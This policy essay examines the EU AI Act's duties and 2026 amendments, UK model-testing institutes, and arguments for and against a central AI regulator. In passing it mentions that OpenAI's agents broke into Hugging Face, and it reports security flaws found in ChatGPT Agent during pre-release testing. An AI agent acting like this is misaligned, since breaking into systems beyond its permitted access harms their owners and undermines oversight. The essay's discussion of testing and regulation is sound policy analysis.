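The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across sectors but contains a list of sectors and uses. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is intended for certain listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift. The Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on uses like these. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these duties apply however the models are later used.

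*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes what the Act requires of those who build and use AI. The developer must document how it built and tested the model, and give firms that build on it the information they need. A firm that puts the model into a high-risk product must assess that product's risks. A hospital or bank using a high-risk system must arrange human oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and stop using it if it proves dangerous. Developers of models that may pose systemic risks must also look for those risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

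Taking notes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software firm and the hospital have few duties under the Act unless the hospital's note-taking assistant counts as a medical device. The laboratory must still give the software firm documentation. If the model is above the threshold and an allergy missing from the notes leads to serious harm, the laboratory must also report what it knows to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. If the AI Office also received a report about the same model from another industry, it could connect the two. But if doctors caught every error in time, there would probably be no serious incident to report.

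The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to correct or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. British regulators have no comparable power over models themselves. But the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it uses them. Before that, it relied partly on a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

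Some firms cannot easily tell which duties they have. A company that retrains a general-purpose model for legal or medical work may become a model developer itself, and Teichmann calls the threshold for this one of the Act's biggest grey areas. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the retraining must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Few hospitals or software firms will do that much retraining, so most will remain users of somebody else's model, even if they change its behaviour considerably.

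### How the 2026 amendments moved the boundary

The Act overlapped with product laws that already covered machines, toys and medical devices. A manufacturer could have had to meet two sets of requirements for one machine. Amendments agreed in 2026 ended the Act's direct application to machinery and left the Commission to add AI requirements through machinery law instead. The Commission has separately proposed a similar change for medical devices.

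The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that firms needed were late. The rules for listed uses, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. In late 2026, the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models are in force, but most of its duties for high-risk uses are not.

Regulation of machinery moved towards sector law, but supervision of some AI services became more centralised. The AI Office gained responsibility for many systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a laboratory's own chatbot. This makes sense, because otherwise a national authority would have had to investigate the chatbot while the AI Office investigated the model inside it.

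National authorities will still enforce most of the high-risk rules. Each of the 27 member states must choose its own, and many missed the August 2025 deadline. Governments can assign oversight of AI in medical devices to the medical device authority and AI in banks to the financial supervisor. The rules are then enforced by people who know the field, but this recreates much of the division that a cross-sector law might have been expected to remove. If a hiring tool treated applicants unfairly in ten countries, ten authorities might each receive a few complaints. A European AI Board is supposed to help them coordinate. The Act lets each government decide how authorities within its country will work together.

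The EU had already seen a version of this problem in data protection. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads, so Ireland's regulator became responsible for many of the largest technology firms, and other countries complained for years about delays. The Act avoids that bottleneck by giving oversight of general-purpose models to a single office in Brussels, but it then depends on that office having enough skilled staff.

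### Institutes that test models

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both set up in 2023, often test models before release. They can find a weakness before any hospital or bank has installed the model, earlier than a sector regulator could.

The arrangement can work well when the developer cooperates. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with another attack could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Sector regulators would probably not have looked for such flaws, and no law required OpenAI to invite the testers.

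The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the British institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about safety. Several of the ten gaps the committee identified in British law concern what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment.

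According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that existing regulators "will be informed by" the AI Security Institute's findings. Those findings help only if a regulator has the power to act on them. In February Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked officials from Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the equality regulator whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. None could, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

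One answer is to give the institute regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes this because companies and other governments might stop trusting the institute as an independent technical body. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing while strengthening its voluntary relationship with developers. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* reports that the institute now belongs to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government.

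Britain separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch establishes why an aircraft crashed and recommends changes, while the Civil Aviation Authority has the power to impose them. An AI testing institute could similarly keep its technical role if another body had a duty to respond to its findings and the power to stop a release.

### The case against a central regulator

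The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, proposes a single AI regulator. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, says the regulator should set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include duties on developers as well as deployers.

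Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines. Both are big businesses that can do great good or great damage, and no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the choice of analogy was central. Governments do not usually regulate a general-purpose technology such as electricity as directly as drugs. Chakrabarti's comparison is also hard to apply in practice, because a medicines regulator judges a drug against the illness it is meant to treat, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against.

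As in the American debate, one argument against a central regulator is that it would know less about each field. Explaining an AI recommendation may help a doctor reject a bad one, but a self-driving car has to brake before anyone could read an explanation. Breeze said that Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within its expertise. Computer Weekly reports that the regulators at the hearing preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. Their argument about expertise is a good one, though they also have an interest in keeping their own powers.

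Some sectors have little expertise to protect. Ofcom told the committee that it had around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012. She also thought health care was well regulated, and social security much less so. Tax officials used automated checks to find people who had left Britain but were still claiming child benefit, and 63 per cent of those identified had not permanently left. A central team of specialists would most help bodies like the Commission, which cannot afford their own.

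A central regulator could also duplicate the work of existing ones. A government that created one would have to decide which body's requirements apply to each product, as the EU did with machinery.

A central law also has to define its subject, and definitions of AI go out of date quickly. The EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations counts the computing used to train a model. The reported performance of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, suggested that developers could achieve a lot with less computing than regulators had assumed. Newer models also do more of their computing when answering questions, which the threshold was not designed to capture. The Commission can update the number or designate a model below it, but it will usually be reacting to what developers have already done.

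A few companies would find it easier to influence one regulator than nineteen. A central AI regulator would deal mainly with a handful of developers, depend on them for information and compete with them for staff. Smakman and Davies studied how Britain regulates medicines, finance and climate emissions, and concluded that regulators become less effective when they must also promote innovation or competitiveness. They recommend that independent bodies, rather than the firms, design the tests, and that several institutions check one another. Sector regulators face a similar risk, because a regulator that depends on one industry can come to share its views.

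### One body or many, models or companies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, considers the same choice at the international level. A single international body could have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and stop firms or governments from choosing whichever forum suits them. It could also be slow and hard to change. In 1947, about twenty countries agreed on tariff cuts within months, while the Uruguay Round of trade talks, with more than 120 countries, took over seven years. A body that wants every country to join may also have to settle for weak rules.

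Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than many separate ones, but that a badly designed one might be worse than none because it would be difficult to replace. This applies fairly well to national governments too, except that Parliament can change a national regulator's powers by passing an Act, while changing a treaty body's powers usually requires the consent of many governments.

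In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest AI developers as companies, instead of regulating each model above a computing threshold or each use. A law might apply, for example, to any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The regulator would then examine how the company manages risk, protects its models from theft and uses them internally, much as a bank supervisor examines a whole bank and not only its loans.

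Supervising AI developers as companies could address some dangers that arise before there is a product. For example, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a supervisor with access to the company could have asked how it isolated them. Rules based on company size would also leave out small firms without anyone having to measure their models. New York's frontier AI law already relies partly on company size.

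Entity-based regulation does not require a central AI regulator. New York put its office inside a financial regulator, and a government that followed Ball and Ramakrishnan could leave hospitals and banks to their existing regulators. Cihon, Maas and Kemp discuss how many institutions there should be, so someone could accept both arguments and favour one small office for the largest developers and many sector regulators for everyone else.

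Such an office would have to receive reports of ordinary faults as well as catastrophic ones, or reports of the missing allergies would still not reach anyone who could correct the model. It would also have trouble with developers abroad. The Commons business committee warns that Chinese companies are releasing more models whose weights anyone can download, and that developers cannot easily control these models after release. A British hospital could run one on its own computers without any contract with the company that made it. Only the hospital's regulator would then have any practical control over how the model is used.
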